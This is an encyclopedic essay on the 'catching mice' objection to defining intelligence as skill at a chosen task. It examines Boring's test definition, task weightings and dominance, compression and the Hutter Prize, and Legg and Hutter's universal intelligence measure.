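# The "catching mice" objection to definitions of intelligence

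## The argument from catching mice

The "catching mice" objection is an argument against defining intelligence as skill at a chosen task. Cats catch mice much better than people do, so if intelligence were skill at catching mice, cats would be more intelligent than people, which hardly anyone believes. Other tasks have other winners. A chess program beats nearly every person at chess, and a file compressor beats cats, people and chess programs at making files smaller. Proponents of the objection conclude that every definition of this form is arbitrary, because a different task could have been chosen.

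The question bears on any claim that one creature or machine is smarter than another, including those made by psychologists, biologists and AI researchers. Some defenders of a definition argue that one task deserves special status. Others drop the single task and define intelligence as success across many different situations, the ability to steer events towards a preferred outcome, the speed at which a system learns, or whatever makes people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The main dispute is whether any of these approaches removes the arbitrary choice or only makes it less obvious.

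A *task-based definition* identifies intelligence with performance on one named task or on a fixed list of tasks. If someone adds chess, mental arithmetic and crosswords to catching mice, the definition is still task-based, because somebody still chose the list. The mouse-catching example has no traceable first source, though versions of it circulate in informal argument. One reader, commenting on Tom's Hardware's *Current AIs only have the IQ level of a cat*, complained that cats know little about the history of mathematics and that ChatGPT "can't catch a mouse or red dot".

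### Two arguments in one

Written out in steps, the objection goes like this:

1. A task-based definition picks a task, T, and counts one system as more intelligent than another exactly when it does better at T.
2. For some choices of T, mouse-catching among them, a cat does better than a person.
3. A person is more intelligent than a cat.
4. So a definition built on one of those tasks is false.
5. For other choices of T the person comes out ahead, but nothing justifies choosing such a task over mouse-catching, except that it gives the ranking people wanted.
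6. So a definition built on one of those other tasks is arbitrary.
7. So every task-based definition is either false or arbitrary.

The *absurd-ranking argument* (steps 1 to 4) is that a definition is wrong if it ranks a plainly less intelligent system above a more intelligent one. The *parity argument* (steps 5 and 6) is that nothing justifies choosing one task over another, so the choice is arbitrary even where the ranking looks right.

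The absurd-ranking argument and the parity argument need different answers. The first is a counterexample, so a better definition can answer it. If the definition uses unfamiliar puzzles instead of catching mice, people rank above cats, chess programs and compressors. This fixes the ranking but doesn't answer the parity argument. Tying shoelaces also puts people above all three, and nobody thinks that intelligence is skill at tying shoelaces. A task can produce the right ranking without being what intelligence consists in, so a defender of puzzles needs a reason for preferring them that wouldn't apply equally to tying shoelaces.

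Conversely, suppose someone had an excellent independent reason for picking text compression. The *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, which offers prize money for shrinking a one-gigabyte sample of Wikipedia, rests on the idea that compression ratios "can be regarded as intelligence measures". Such a reason would answer the parity argument, but a compressor would still outrank every human being, and the defender would have to accept that ranking or explain it away.

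*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) tries the second course. It defines a system's "intelligence density" as log₂ N divided by C, where N is the number of independent outputs the system can produce and C is the length in bits of its full description. An XOR gate, a circuit element that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, has a four-bit description and a density of 0.25. Choi puts the description of a human brain's synapses at around 10¹⁴ bits, so within a fixed domain the gate ranks far above the brain. Choi accepts this result and compares density to temperature, since a small flame is hotter than a large room even though the room holds far more heat. Choi judges a system by whether its density keeps growing as its range of inputs grows, and the gate's range cannot grow.

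This answers the absurd ranking fairly well, with the drawback that a higher intelligence density no longer means a system is more intelligent. It is a weaker answer to the parity argument, because Choi holds that intelligence is always relative to some domain of inputs and outputs, and someone still has to choose which domains to consider.

The two strands also fit together less well than they seem. Step 3 assumes that there is a fact about who is more intelligent, and that people can know it before they have a definition. Anyone who holds a strong form of the parity argument doubts that there is such a fact. Desmond and Haslam, in *What is intelligent life?*, put slime moulds, border collies and ChatGPT on one list and raise the possibility that nothing on it has intelligence. A commenter in the LessWrong forum's *Open Thread October 2009* placed the concept "somewhere between a category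 error and a fallacy of compression", which is roughly the mistake of lumping different things together under one word. If that is right, ranking the cat highest isn't absurd, because no ranking is correct.

A consistent objector must therefore either give up step 3 and argue that there is nothing to define, or keep it and argue for a milder form of parity. In the milder form, some rankings are right, but a task needs a better justification than agreeing with them. This form is probably harder to answer, because the objector who uses it accepts so much of the defender's position.

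Step 3 looks convincing when the rival is a cat, but less so when it is a machine. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* relays the view that most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike, and that the standard for intelligence changes each time the systems improve. If people stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence whenever a machine masters it, the absurd-ranking argument can never fail, so its successes provide little evidence.

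### What the tests test

The force of the objection also depends on the role the task plays. A *definition* states what intelligence is. A *measure* is a rule that assigns it a number. A *test* is a procedure, such as setting certain problems with a time limit and counting the right answers. An *indicator* is anything that tends to accompany intelligence in some group and so gives evidence of it. For fever, the definition is an abnormally high body temperature, the measure is degrees Celsius, the test is a thermometer under the tongue, and flushed cheeks are an indicator. Runners on a cold morning have flushed cheeks but no fever. This refutes a definition of fever as flushed cheeks, but flushed cheeks can still give a doctor reason to take a sick child's temperature.

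Similarly, a cat that is better at catching mice may well be cleverer than other cats. Mouse-catching can therefore indicate intelligence among cats, even though any cat is better at it than any person. It fails only as a definition of intelligence or as a measure meant to cover both species.

In 1923 the American psychologist Edwin Boring, in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, gave what looks like the purest task-based definition on record: "Intelligence is what the tests test." He was writing during a public quarrel over the tests that the US Army had given to recruits in the First World War. The journalist Walter Lippmann (1922), in *The Mystery of the "A" Men*, had complained that people take an intelligence test for a measure like a foot rule because its results are numbers. He pointed out that people have learned to isolate length and weight wherever they occur, in soldiers, bricks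 or chlorine molecules. A week later, in *The Reliability of Intelligence Tests*, he imagined a committee of four sporting figures, among them Walter Camp and Bernard Darwin, told to devise tests of no more than an hour that would measure every man's true athletic capacity for his whole career. Camp's game was American football and Darwin's was golf, so they would probably have proposed different tests.

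Boring claimed less with his slogan than its reputation suggests. He called it a narrow definition and the only point from which a rigorous discussion could start, to be used "until further scientific observation allows us to extend the definition". Psychologists had tests but no agreed account of what they measured, so he used the tests as a provisional definition and proposed to extend it by looking for correlations. If people who did well on the tests also did well at something else, he would conclude that the other thing drew partly on intelligence. He denied that anyone had a test of pure intelligence, because he thought each test also draws on some special ability, such as arithmetic, and that these abilities roughly cancel out only when testers combine many tests. He mentioned army surgeons who scored low on the tests but were perfectly competent at surgery.

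Boring also had an answer to the cat example. Experimenters of the time tested animals by having them learn a maze or open a puzzle-box. Boring objected that performance on such a task reflects a special ability as well as the common factor, so the task cannot count as a test of intelligence until somebody shows a correlation. On this view, catching mice does not by itself show that a cat is intelligent, so the absurd ranking does not follow.

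But the parity argument then applies to what the correlation is measured against. For Boring, that was the existing tests, whose contents psychologists had chosen. If they had started with tests of stalking, pouncing and waiting by a hole, the same procedure would have led them to whatever those tasks have in common.

Even a good indicator of intelligence can fail outside the group for which it was established. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) note that current language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, but deny that this makes the models as generally intelligent as people. They argue that success at such puzzles correlates, at best, with a wider capacity in humans.

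### Seventy-one definitions

The objection may attack a kind of definition that nobody holds. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers 18 definitions from dictionaries and other collective sources, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. None of the 71 names a concrete task such as chess. The closest are the few that mention tests. One paraphrases Boring's definition but omits his proviso. Another, by James Drever, refers to performing "tests or tasks, involving the grasping of relationships". The third is Hans Eysenck's "Intelligence C", the level of performance on psychometric tests, which was one of three senses of the word that he distinguished.

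The usual answer to the objection in this collection is to require generality. A statement signed by 52 experts describes intelligence as "a very general mental capability". Arthur Jensen defines it as "a general factor that runs through all types of performance". David Fogel requires adaptive behaviour "in a range of environments", and Hassan Masum requires only doing well at a broad range of tasks. Others appeal to novelty, such as Walter Bingham, who refers to the ability "to solve new problems". In Legg and Hutter's summary of the common ground, intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They formalised this idea in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) by summing expected reward over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight.

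A smaller group of definitions lets a culture or an individual choose the tasks. Howard Gardner's definition refers to problems and products "valued within one or more cultural settings". Robert Sternberg defines "successful intelligence" as skill at achieving "whatever it is you want to attain in your life". These definitions avoid a list drawn up by psychologists, but a cat that catches mice can again qualify as intelligent, since mice are a large part of what a farm cat wants to attain. The *World Book Encyclopedia* definition, "the ability to adapt to the environment", has the same problem because it refers to only one environment, and a cat in a barn has adapted to its environment very well.

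Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, was unimpressed with most of the catalogue. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) he dismissed the definitions from dictionaries and psychologists as "mere black boxes containing human parts". That is harsh but not baseless. Words like "understand", "judgement" and "reason" name no task, so the mice objection does not apply to them directly. But they also give little help in deciding whether a chess program or a cat understands, judges or reasons, and anyone who has to decide ends up setting a task.

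AI researchers have set many tests of intelligence. In *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2022) writes that since the beginnings of the field, people have believed that certain tasks, such as proving theorems, playing games or holding a conversation, are proper indicators of intelligence. He sees this tradition continuing in today's benchmarks. Other researchers select a collection of tasks and combine the scores into a total. *A Definition of AGI*, a recent proposal for measuring artificial general intelligence, does this by taking the mental abilities of a well-educated adult as its standard and scoring AI systems with the kinds of test that psychologists give to people. Wang thinks no test can be conclusive evidence, because any selection of problems brings in some bias.

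The crude approach of judging intelligence by a single task is more common in tests of machines than in written definitions. The serious alternative is to appeal to generality, but "a wide range of tasks" does not give a ranking until someone specifies which tasks are included and how much each one counts.

### What a weighting can and cannot change

The *weighting* is the rule for how much each task counts towards the total. A small example with invented scores, from 0 (hopeless) to 1 (the best possible), shows how much the result depends on the weighting.

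| System | Mice | Chess | Text compression | New puzzles | Average, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.475 |
| Cat | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.275 |
| Chess program | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Compressor | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

With equal weights the human wins comfortably. Now give mice a weight of *w* and let the other three tasks share the rest equally, so that each gets (1 − *w*)/3. The human's scores on those three add up to 1.7 and the cat's to 0.2, which gives

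- human: 0.2*w* + 1.7(1 − *w*)/3
- cat: 0.9*w* + 0.2(1 − *w*)/3

The cat's total minus the human's is 0.7*w* − 0.5(1 − *w*), or 1.2*w* − 0.5, so the cat outscores the human when *w* exceeds 5/12 (about 42%). By the same calculation, the chess program comes first when chess carries more than 14/29 of the total (about 48%), and the compressor when compression carries more than 16/37 (about 43%), so any of the four can come first, depending on the weights.

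The cat can win even with equal weights if the list of tasks changes. On the original list, it wins only if catching mice counts more than twice as much as any other task, which might reassure a defender because such a lopsided weighting looks rigged. But suppose the list instead has separate entries for catching mice by day, catching mice by night and catching rats, with the same scores of 0.2 and 0.9 on each. With six equally weighted tasks, the cat leads by 0.483 to 0.383. Equal weighting is therefore not neutral, because the result depends on how finely someone has divided each kind of activity.

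Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the parity argument at this level. They imagine a taxonomy of cognitive tasks, a weight for each, and a formula for combining the results, perhaps one that heavily penalizes failure at anything important. Model X might then give a system an intelligence of 3.56. They argue that there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different number. They accept that chess machines are narrower than people by almost any reasonable standard, but they object to putting intelligence on a single scale.

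For some pairs of systems, no choice of weights can reverse the ranking. One system *dominates* another if it is at least as good at every task on the list and better at one or more. If we add a kitten to the table, with 0.4 for mice, 0 for chess, 0 for compression and 0.1 for new puzzles, the cat's total minus the kitten's is 0.5 times the weight on mice plus 0.1 times the weight on puzzles. Weights are never negative, so the kitten can never come out ahead, and it can tie only if mice and puzzles both have a weight of zero. Stretching or squeezing a task's scoring scale doesn't change this, so long as better performances still get higher scores.

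The converse also holds. If neither of two systems dominates the other, each is better at some task and ranks higher when that task gets all the weight. A ranking of two systems is therefore the same under every choice of weights only when one dominates the other. No system dominates another in the original table. Without the mouse-catching task, the human would dominate the cat, scoring higher on all three remaining tasks, so the cat can rank higher only if catching mice is given weight.

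Dominance gives a partial order, a ranking in which some pairs cannot be ranked against each other. Wang considers this a respectable result. He thinks comparison is more basic than measurement, and that one can sometimes say A is more intelligent than B without having a number for either. Even among versions of NARS, his own reasoning system, he expects only a partial order, because the outcome of a comparison can still depend on the environment and the tasks.

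This ranking is modest, and it depends on which tasks are on the list. Adding a task can end one system's dominance over another, but it can't create dominance where each system was already better at something. For example, a grown cat no longer dominates a kitten if the list includes following a mouse under a shed, because the kitten fits through gaps that stop the cat. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that people cannot detect electrical fields in water or dodge softballs while hovering in place. If the list included such tasks, a human would not dominate a fish or a hummingbird. Anyone who wants to rank humans above these animals has to explain why such tasks should be left off the list or count for very little.

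## The case for compression as the privileged task

A defender of task-based definitions can also deny that all tasks are equal, but then needs a reason for choosing one task that would not apply just as well to tying shoelaces. Data compression probably has the best-developed case. Compressing data well and predicting it well are the same ability, and prediction helps with almost anything an agent might want to do. On this view, compression, unlike catching mice, is part of nearly every other task.

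### Why prediction and compression are equivalent

Lossless compression rewrites a file in fewer bits, from which a program can recover the original exactly. Suppose a compressor reads a file one symbol at a time and, before each one, assigns a probability to every symbol that could come next. It must then set how many bits to use for each possible symbol.

There are few short codewords: only two have one bit (0 and 1) and only four have two. The decompressor also has to tell codewords apart when they follow each other without gaps, so giving one symbol a short codeword means giving others longer ones. A codeword of *n* bits takes a share 2⁻ⁿ of the available room, and the shares cannot add up to more than 1. The average length is lowest when each symbol's share equals its probability *p*, which makes its codeword −log₂ *p* bits long.

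For example, let A, B, C and D have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 follow the rule and take 1.75 bits per symbol on average, against 2 bits for a code that treats the four alike. More generally, the cost of a symbol depends on how strongly the compressor expected it:

| Probability given to the symbol that occurs | Cost in bits |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
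| 0.25 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 6.64 |

Doubling the probability of the symbol that actually occurs saves exactly one bit, as the researcher Tommy He (2026), in *tufazip*, points out. The costs add up over the file, so its total length is

L = −Σ log₂ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the symbol at position *t* and the probability takes account of everything before it.

A compressor can't write 0.15 of a bit, so many use *arithmetic coding*, which turns the whole file into a single number. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible symbols in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the part belonging to the symbol that occurred, then divides that part the same way for the next symbol. If three symbols in a row had probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, the remaining interval is 0.405 wide. Specifying a number inside it takes about −log₂ 0.405, or 1.3 bits, which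 is the sum of the bits needed for each symbol. The decompressor runs the same predictor, rebuilds the same intervals and recovers the symbols from the number. For long files, the result is within a couple of bits of the theoretical minimum, according to *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026).

The equivalence also holds in the other direction. Suppose a compressor would need 3 more bits if the file continued with "b" and 8 more if it continued with "q". By the same formula, it treats "b" as 2⁵, or 32, times more likely than "q". So every compressor contains a predictor, even if its programmer never thought of it that way.

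Greene points out that pretraining a language model is training it to compress. Developers adjust the model to reduce the average of −log₂ *p* over a large body of text, and that average is the compressed length divided by the number of symbols.

### One unit for every kind of knowledge

The FAQ for the *Human Knowledge Compression Contest* illustrates how much can go into a prediction by removing twelve words from a passage about markup languages. A reader with no English could fill a few gaps by matching patterns. Filling in "represented" takes some grasp of how verbs work, "two" takes counting, and "SGML" takes expertise in the subject. Each of these abilities would help a compressor shorten the file.

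Compression has an advantage over a list of tasks. Someone who tests grammar, counting and technical knowledge separately has to decide how much weight to give each, whereas a compressor's savings are all in bits and can be added. But the total depends on the file. A file with more arithmetic in it rewards arithmetic more, so whoever chooses the file also chooses the weighting.

A defender can't avoid this by asking for a compressor that does well on every possible file, because none exists. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻⁹ strings that are at least ten bits shorter, so any one method can shorten fewer than one string in 500 by ten bits or more. A compressor does well by assigning its short outputs to the files it is likely to receive.

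In theory, a compressor should favor files that have a short description. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a given *reference machine*, the universal computer whose language the programs use. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity because a short loop prints them, whereas a million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list.

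In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff turned this idea into a method of prediction. Franz (2015), in *Artificial general intelligence through recursive data compression and grounded reasoning*, gives *Solomonoff's prior* as

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p that output x,

where |p| is the length of the program in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight. Suppose just two programs fit the data so far, one of 10 bits that continues with a 1 and one of 13 bits that continues with a 0. Their weights are 2⁻¹⁰ and 2⁻¹³, a ratio of 8 to 1, so the prediction is a 1 with probability 8/9. Solomonoff proved that for any sequence a program can generate, the probability given to the correct next symbol approaches 1 as the data grow.

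This result is the main reason to think compression is more than an arbitrary choice. If an agent's world follows any computable rule, a good enough compressor will eventually predict it, so the result isn't limited to spelling or Wikipedia.

However, no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity above a billion bits. This is a contradiction, because by definition no short program can print such a string. Solomonoff's prior is also uncomputable, so real compressors must use approximations, each of which works better on some data than on others. The theory also leaves open the choice of reference machine.

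Franz suggests a way to measure real compressors without choosing a particular test file. Researchers would run every program up to a certain length for a limited time, collect the outputs, and check how close a compressor comes to the best description of each. A compressor that finds the best descriptions would score 1 at that level, and researchers would then raise the limit. This comes much closer to testing general compression than any single file could, although Franz doubts that any existing algorithm could pass, even at the complexity today's computers can handle.

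The contest's FAQ uses the digits of π to show that insight and compression go together, since a person who recognises them can replace a thousand digits with a short program and predict the next one. Franz replies, in effect, that the first few digits may not contain enough information for anyone to infer π from the data alone, and that people recognise it because they already know some geometry. A good compression score can therefore reflect prior knowledge as much as the ability to find patterns.

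### The Hutter Prize

Marcus Hutter, who helped define universal intelligence, has sponsored the Human Knowledge Compression Contest, or Hutter Prize, since 2006. The rationale on its page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, is that "intelligence is a slippery concept, file sizes are hard numbers". Entrants must compress enwik9, a one-gigabyte Wikipedia file, using less than 10 GB of memory and about 50 hours of running time. The award for beating the record is €500,000 multiplied by the percentage improvement, which must be at least 1%.

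The score includes the size of the decompression program. Otherwise an entrant could put all of Wikipedia inside the program and submit an empty archive. In the FAQ, the total is the length of the model plus log₂(1/P), where P is the probability that the model assigns to the data. A model that stores the whole file assigns it a probability of 1, so the second term is zero, but the model itself is as long as the file. A model that treats every file as equally likely is tiny but saves no space. To win, an entrant has to find regularities that take less space to describe than they save.

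In April 2026 the record was 110,793,128 bytes, about a ninth of the original size. Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set it in September 2024 with a program called fx2-cmix and won €7,950. Their result is about 5% smaller than the 2019 starting point of 116,673,681 bytes. *cmix-obias*, a submission prepared since then, builds on another recent program, cmix-lex.

It is doubtful how far these gains reflect general ability. The Hutter Prize rules allow a program to fail on every input except enwik9. The changes in *fx2-cmix* included a transformation specific to Wikipedia and a new order for the articles.

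The FAQ replies that hand-written rules will help only up to a point, and that a program that learns the rules from the data will do better and will also work on other texts. It adds that enwik9 holds about as much non-visual knowledge as an average adult, so tuning a program to the file is tuning it to human environments. The first point is reasonable. The second seems to supply the premise the parity argument depends on, because the reason for choosing Wikipedia is now that it contains the sort of thing people know. The same mathematics would apply to a contest to compress recordings of ultrasonic mouse calls.

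### The file compressor still beats the person

Even if compression deserves its special status, ranking by skill at compressing files again gives an absurd result, because the common program gzip outranks every human being. In Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark*, which uses the same Wikipedia file, gzip shrinks the file to 323 million bytes in less than two minutes, mainly by replacing repeated strings with references to earlier copies. An unaided person would need about 15 months without sleep just to read a billion characters at 25 a second.

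The defender can say that this confuses a person's predictions with the clerical work of writing them down. A fairer test would have the person guess the next letter and leave the coding to a machine. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, used people's guesses to estimate how much information English text carries. Mahoney's *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* puts Shannon's estimate at about 1 bit per character. Gzip needs about 2.6 bits per character on enwik9, so a person with a coding machine would probably beat it comfortably.

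This reply works against gzip but not against the best compressors. The Hutter Prize record comes to about 0.9 bits per character. Mahoney's benchmark has looser hardware limits. Its leader in November 2026, cmix-neif 2.0, needed 89.35 MB, or about 0.7 bits per character, according to Tom's Hardware's *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB*. The comparison with Shannon's figure is rough, because Wikipedia's markup is easier to predict than ordinary prose. Still, these programs appear to perform somewhere near human level, but hardly anyone would call them about as intelligent as a person.

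A defender might appeal to Mahoney's argument that *ideal* text compression would be equivalent to passing the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. This is plausible, since a program that could calculate the exact probability of each human reply could hold a conversation by choosing replies at random according to those probabilities. On this view, spelling and repetition account for the early savings, while the last few hundredths of a bit depend on understanding. But then the compression score is a poor measure of any program short of the ideal, because the size of a saving is not a reliable guide to how much understanding it took.

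Counting the size of the model creates further odd rankings. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang and colleagues (2023) attached an arithmetic coder to pretrained language models and used them to compress text, images and audio. The models were trained mostly on text, so their ability to compress images and audio is some evidence that the ability is general. One of them, Chinchilla, needed 0.664 bits per byte on enwik9, or about 83 MB for the whole file, better than any of the records above. But Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, which take up 140 GB at two bytes each. Under the Hutter Prize's scoring, its total would therefore be 140 times the size of the original file.

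The critique *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* calculates that a model one terabyte larger than its rival, saving an extra 0.01 bits per byte, would have to compress about 800 terabytes of text to make up for its size. The essay concludes that a model like GPT-5 is "stupider than a cat" by the prize's literal objective. Tommy He's compressor, tufazip, shows the same effect on a smaller scale. It is a neural network that keeps learning as it works through the file. Tom's Hardware reports that a larger pretrained starting model predicted the text better and cut the compressed data to 99.17 MB, but the model's extra size outweighed the saving.

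The size rule is reasonable, because without it entrants could memorise the file. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* proposes to prevent memorisation without the size rule, by testing programs on Wikipedia edits that nobody has made yet. This test would probably rank GPT-5 above gzip. But the theory was meant to establish the special status of a different task, in which the program with the shortest total description wins.

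### Prediction alone does nothing

To catch a mouse, an agent has to want it and work out which movement will get it, even if it can predict perfectly where the mouse will appear. The contest's FAQ allows for this by naming compression and utility maximisation as the two key concepts in a formal definition of intelligence and leaving the choice of actions to decision theory. Hutter's own theoretical agent, AIXI, adds planning to Solomonoff's method of prediction.

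Goals also affect which predictions are useful. Suppose two programs watch a film of a barn wall with a mouse hole in it. One models the flicker of light on the planks and saves 1,000 bits a second, but doesn't predict the mouse at all. The other saves only 10 bits a second, all of them by predicting when the mouse will come out. The first is a hundred times better at compression, but only the second would help a cat catch the mouse. Code length weights each prediction by the bits it saves, regardless of how useful the prediction is.

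In debates about compression and intelligence on the LessWrong forum around 2010 and 2011, the commenter timtyler said the core technical problem of machine intelligence was stream compression, the compression of data as they arrive. This commenter compared a mind's ability to find patterns to an aircraft's lift, since each is the most central requirement but not the only one. An agent that uses a compressor to predict the results of its actions will act better if the compressor improves.

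A critic replied that this has the relationship backwards. Very good compression requires intelligence, so a compression score might set a lower bound on a system's intelligence without being a good proxy for it. The best possible compressor of Wikipedia would have to understand English, but an improvement in compression need not be a step towards that understanding. The critic pointed out that the compressors of the time barely used grammar. Text could match all the statistics those programs used and still be ungrammatical.

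They also disagreed about whether uncomputability matters. timtyler proposed to search through programs and skip any that ran for more than an hour. An opponent calculated that if one program in ten got stuck, checking all programs of up to 24 bits would take almost 400 years. The figure is right, since there are about 33 million such programs. timtyler answered that the procedure was meant to be computable, not fast. That is a fair answer to the charge of uncomputability, but it doesn't explain how anyone would find the patterns in a reasonable time, which was the opponent's real complaint. The opponent thought that programmers supplied most of the insight in existing compressors, while timtyler thought that the world is regular enough for general methods to find patterns their programmers never anticipated.

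Language models have since given timtyler's side more support than the critics expected. Developers trained them on what is in effect a compression objective, and the models learned grammar and much else without anyone writing in the rules. But these were very large models trained on enormous amounts of text, which the Hutter Prize excludes. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* finds that the contest has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI in 20 years. So compression looks like a very good training objective, but the critics were still right that a better score in a compression contest need not mean a more intelligent program.

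### Identity, necessity and evidence

People who say that compression and intelligence are closely related may mean any of the following:

- Compression *is* intelligence, so the better compressor is always the more intelligent system.
- Compression is *necessary* for intelligence, so nothing can be intelligent without being able to compress.
- Compression *indicates* intelligence, so a better score is evidence of more of it, at least within some group.

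Compression is a task-based definition of intelligence only if the two are claimed to be identical, and gzip is a counterexample to that claim because it compresses better than an unaided person. Defenders could accept that gzip is more intelligent than the person, but that changes the meaning of the word. They could also redefine the task as prediction with unlimited help from a coding machine. People would then outrank gzip, but the best compressors would still score near human level even though they choose no actions.

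It is more plausible that compressing well is necessary for intelligence. A system that succeeds in many unfamiliar situations must anticipate something about them, and anyone who could read its expectations as probabilities could use them to build a compressor. But to succeed, the system only has to predict what matters to it. A cat that ignores the flicker on the planks would be a poor compressor of the whole barn film. The FAQ concedes that human brains probably discard detail too, and replies that adding a table of corrections can make any lossy compressor lossless. That is true, but for the cat the corrections would make up nearly the whole file. So a system could be good at everything it tries to do and still have a very poor total code length.

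There is direct evidence for compression as an indicator of intelligence. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared how well different language models compress outside text with their average scores on standard benchmarks. According to Tommy He's summary, the two correlate closely across the models they studied. This is the kind of correlation that Boring asked for, and it makes compression a useful, low-compute check on a new language model. Tommy He nevertheless calls compression of a single file "a limited measure of intelligence".

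Some evidence also comes from problems that don't look like text. ARC Prize, which runs contests on abstract visual puzzles, gave third place in its paper awards to CompressARC, a system that looks for the shortest description of each puzzle. Without pretraining or outside data, it solved roughly 20–34% of the puzzles in the first version of the test, but only about 4% in the harder second version. The second-placed system, which trains a language model on its own attempts at solutions, reached up to 52% on the first version. Searching for short descriptions can solve some new problems without pretraining or outside data, though it was not the best method in that contest.

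Huang and colleagues found the correlation among language models, which resemble each other in design and training. Nobody has shown that it extends to cats, people or programs like cmix. A programmer could make cmix take a multiple-choice test by having it pick the answer that adds the fewest bits to the file, but its excellent compression of Wikipedia gives little reason to expect it to do well.

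## Success across all computable environments

Even a better task, such as compression, has to be defended as the right choice. Legg and Hutter try to avoid choosing by including every computable task. They define a system's intelligence as the weighted total of its scores on catching mice, chess, compression and infinitely many other tasks. If a person scores higher than a cat, it is because the cat can do very few tasks besides catching mice.

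### What the expert definitions have in common

Legg and Hutter begin with ten informal definitions of human intelligence and look for common features. Nearly all describe an individual dealing with something outside itself, such as an environment or a problem. Many mention success, as in the psychologist W. F. Dearborn's "capacity to learn or to profit by experience". Success implies a goal, but the definitions don't specify which one. They also stress learning and new situations, so the individual can't know everything about the environment beforehand. Legg and Hutter combine these features and define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

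The agreement exists partly because they picked ten definitions that, in their view, take a similar perspective. They discuss others separately. They argue that Lewis Terman's "ability to carry on abstract thinking" only moves the problem to defining abstract thinking. When a definition lists abilities such as reasoning and planning, they treat these as means to success, which other kinds of system might achieve through abilities that people lack.

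In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, their shorter first version, Legg and Hutter (2006) expected some researchers to reject the definition. They replied that even those researchers would agree that anyone building machines should want a flexible capacity to succeed at many problems. This is a plausible reason to want such machines, but not yet a reason to call the capacity intelligence.

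### Agents, environments and rewards

In the formal version, an agent and an environment take turns. In each cycle, the environment sends an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent may use the whole history so far to choose its action.

The agent learns its goal from the reward. Animal trainers use rewards because they can't explain a goal to a dog or a cat, and Legg and Hutter did the same because they didn't want to assume that every agent understands language. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent earns a reward if it correctly guesses how many will land heads. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one, but if the coins are biased, a good learner will notice and change its guess.

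Adding up rewards to compare agents raises a problem, because which agent is better can depend on how much later rewards count. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle, while another explores for 80 cycles at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1 per cycle. After 100 cycles the explorer has earned 36 and the other agent about 90. The explorer catches up after about 640 cycles and leads from then on.

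The usual remedy is to discount rewards, such as by multiplying them by 0.95 for each cycle of delay. But an agent that discounts at this rate plans only about 20 cycles ahead, and any fixed horizon is too short for some task. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Each environment then has its own schedule of early and late rewards, and Legg points out in his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), that the full set of environments contains every possible schedule. The coin game qualifies only if its rewards shrink fast enough. The bound also prevents one environment with enormous rewards from determining an agent's total score across environments.

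Some critics called the bound unrealistic because the universe has no such rule. Legg and Hutter seem right to reply that a reward is an interpretation of the state of the world, like the pain of touching something hot, and not something the universe itself assigns. The bound therefore restricts how someone scores the world, not the world itself.

The environments must also be computable, meaning that a program can calculate the probability of every observation and reward. Without this condition, some environments would have no finite description and nobody could run them on a computer. The condition still allows chance, because a program can calculate the odds of a coin toss without predicting the result. Legg and Hutter add that all known laws of physics are computable in this sense.

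### The formula

The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E.

- π is the agent, treated as a rule that turns a history into the next action.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ. It lies between 0 and 1.
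- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, in bits.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of μ, which halves with every extra bit.

Some environments have to count more than others, because there are infinitely many and equal weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter favour the simple ones for a separate reason, Occam's razor, which is the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next, but 58 would be marked wrong on an intelligence test.

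Legg and Hutter also want to separate intelligence from luck. In one of their examples, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. "Yes" wins the note and "no" loses it. On the thirteenth note, any sensible player would say yes, but the questioner shoots anyone who does. A player who missed the pattern might say no and survive. They conclude that a measure should reward agents, on average, for applying Occam's razor, even though doing so sometimes leads to a bad result.

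Giving simple environments more weight has that effect, but someone who doubts Occam's razor has no reason to accept the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The weights also depend on the reference machine.

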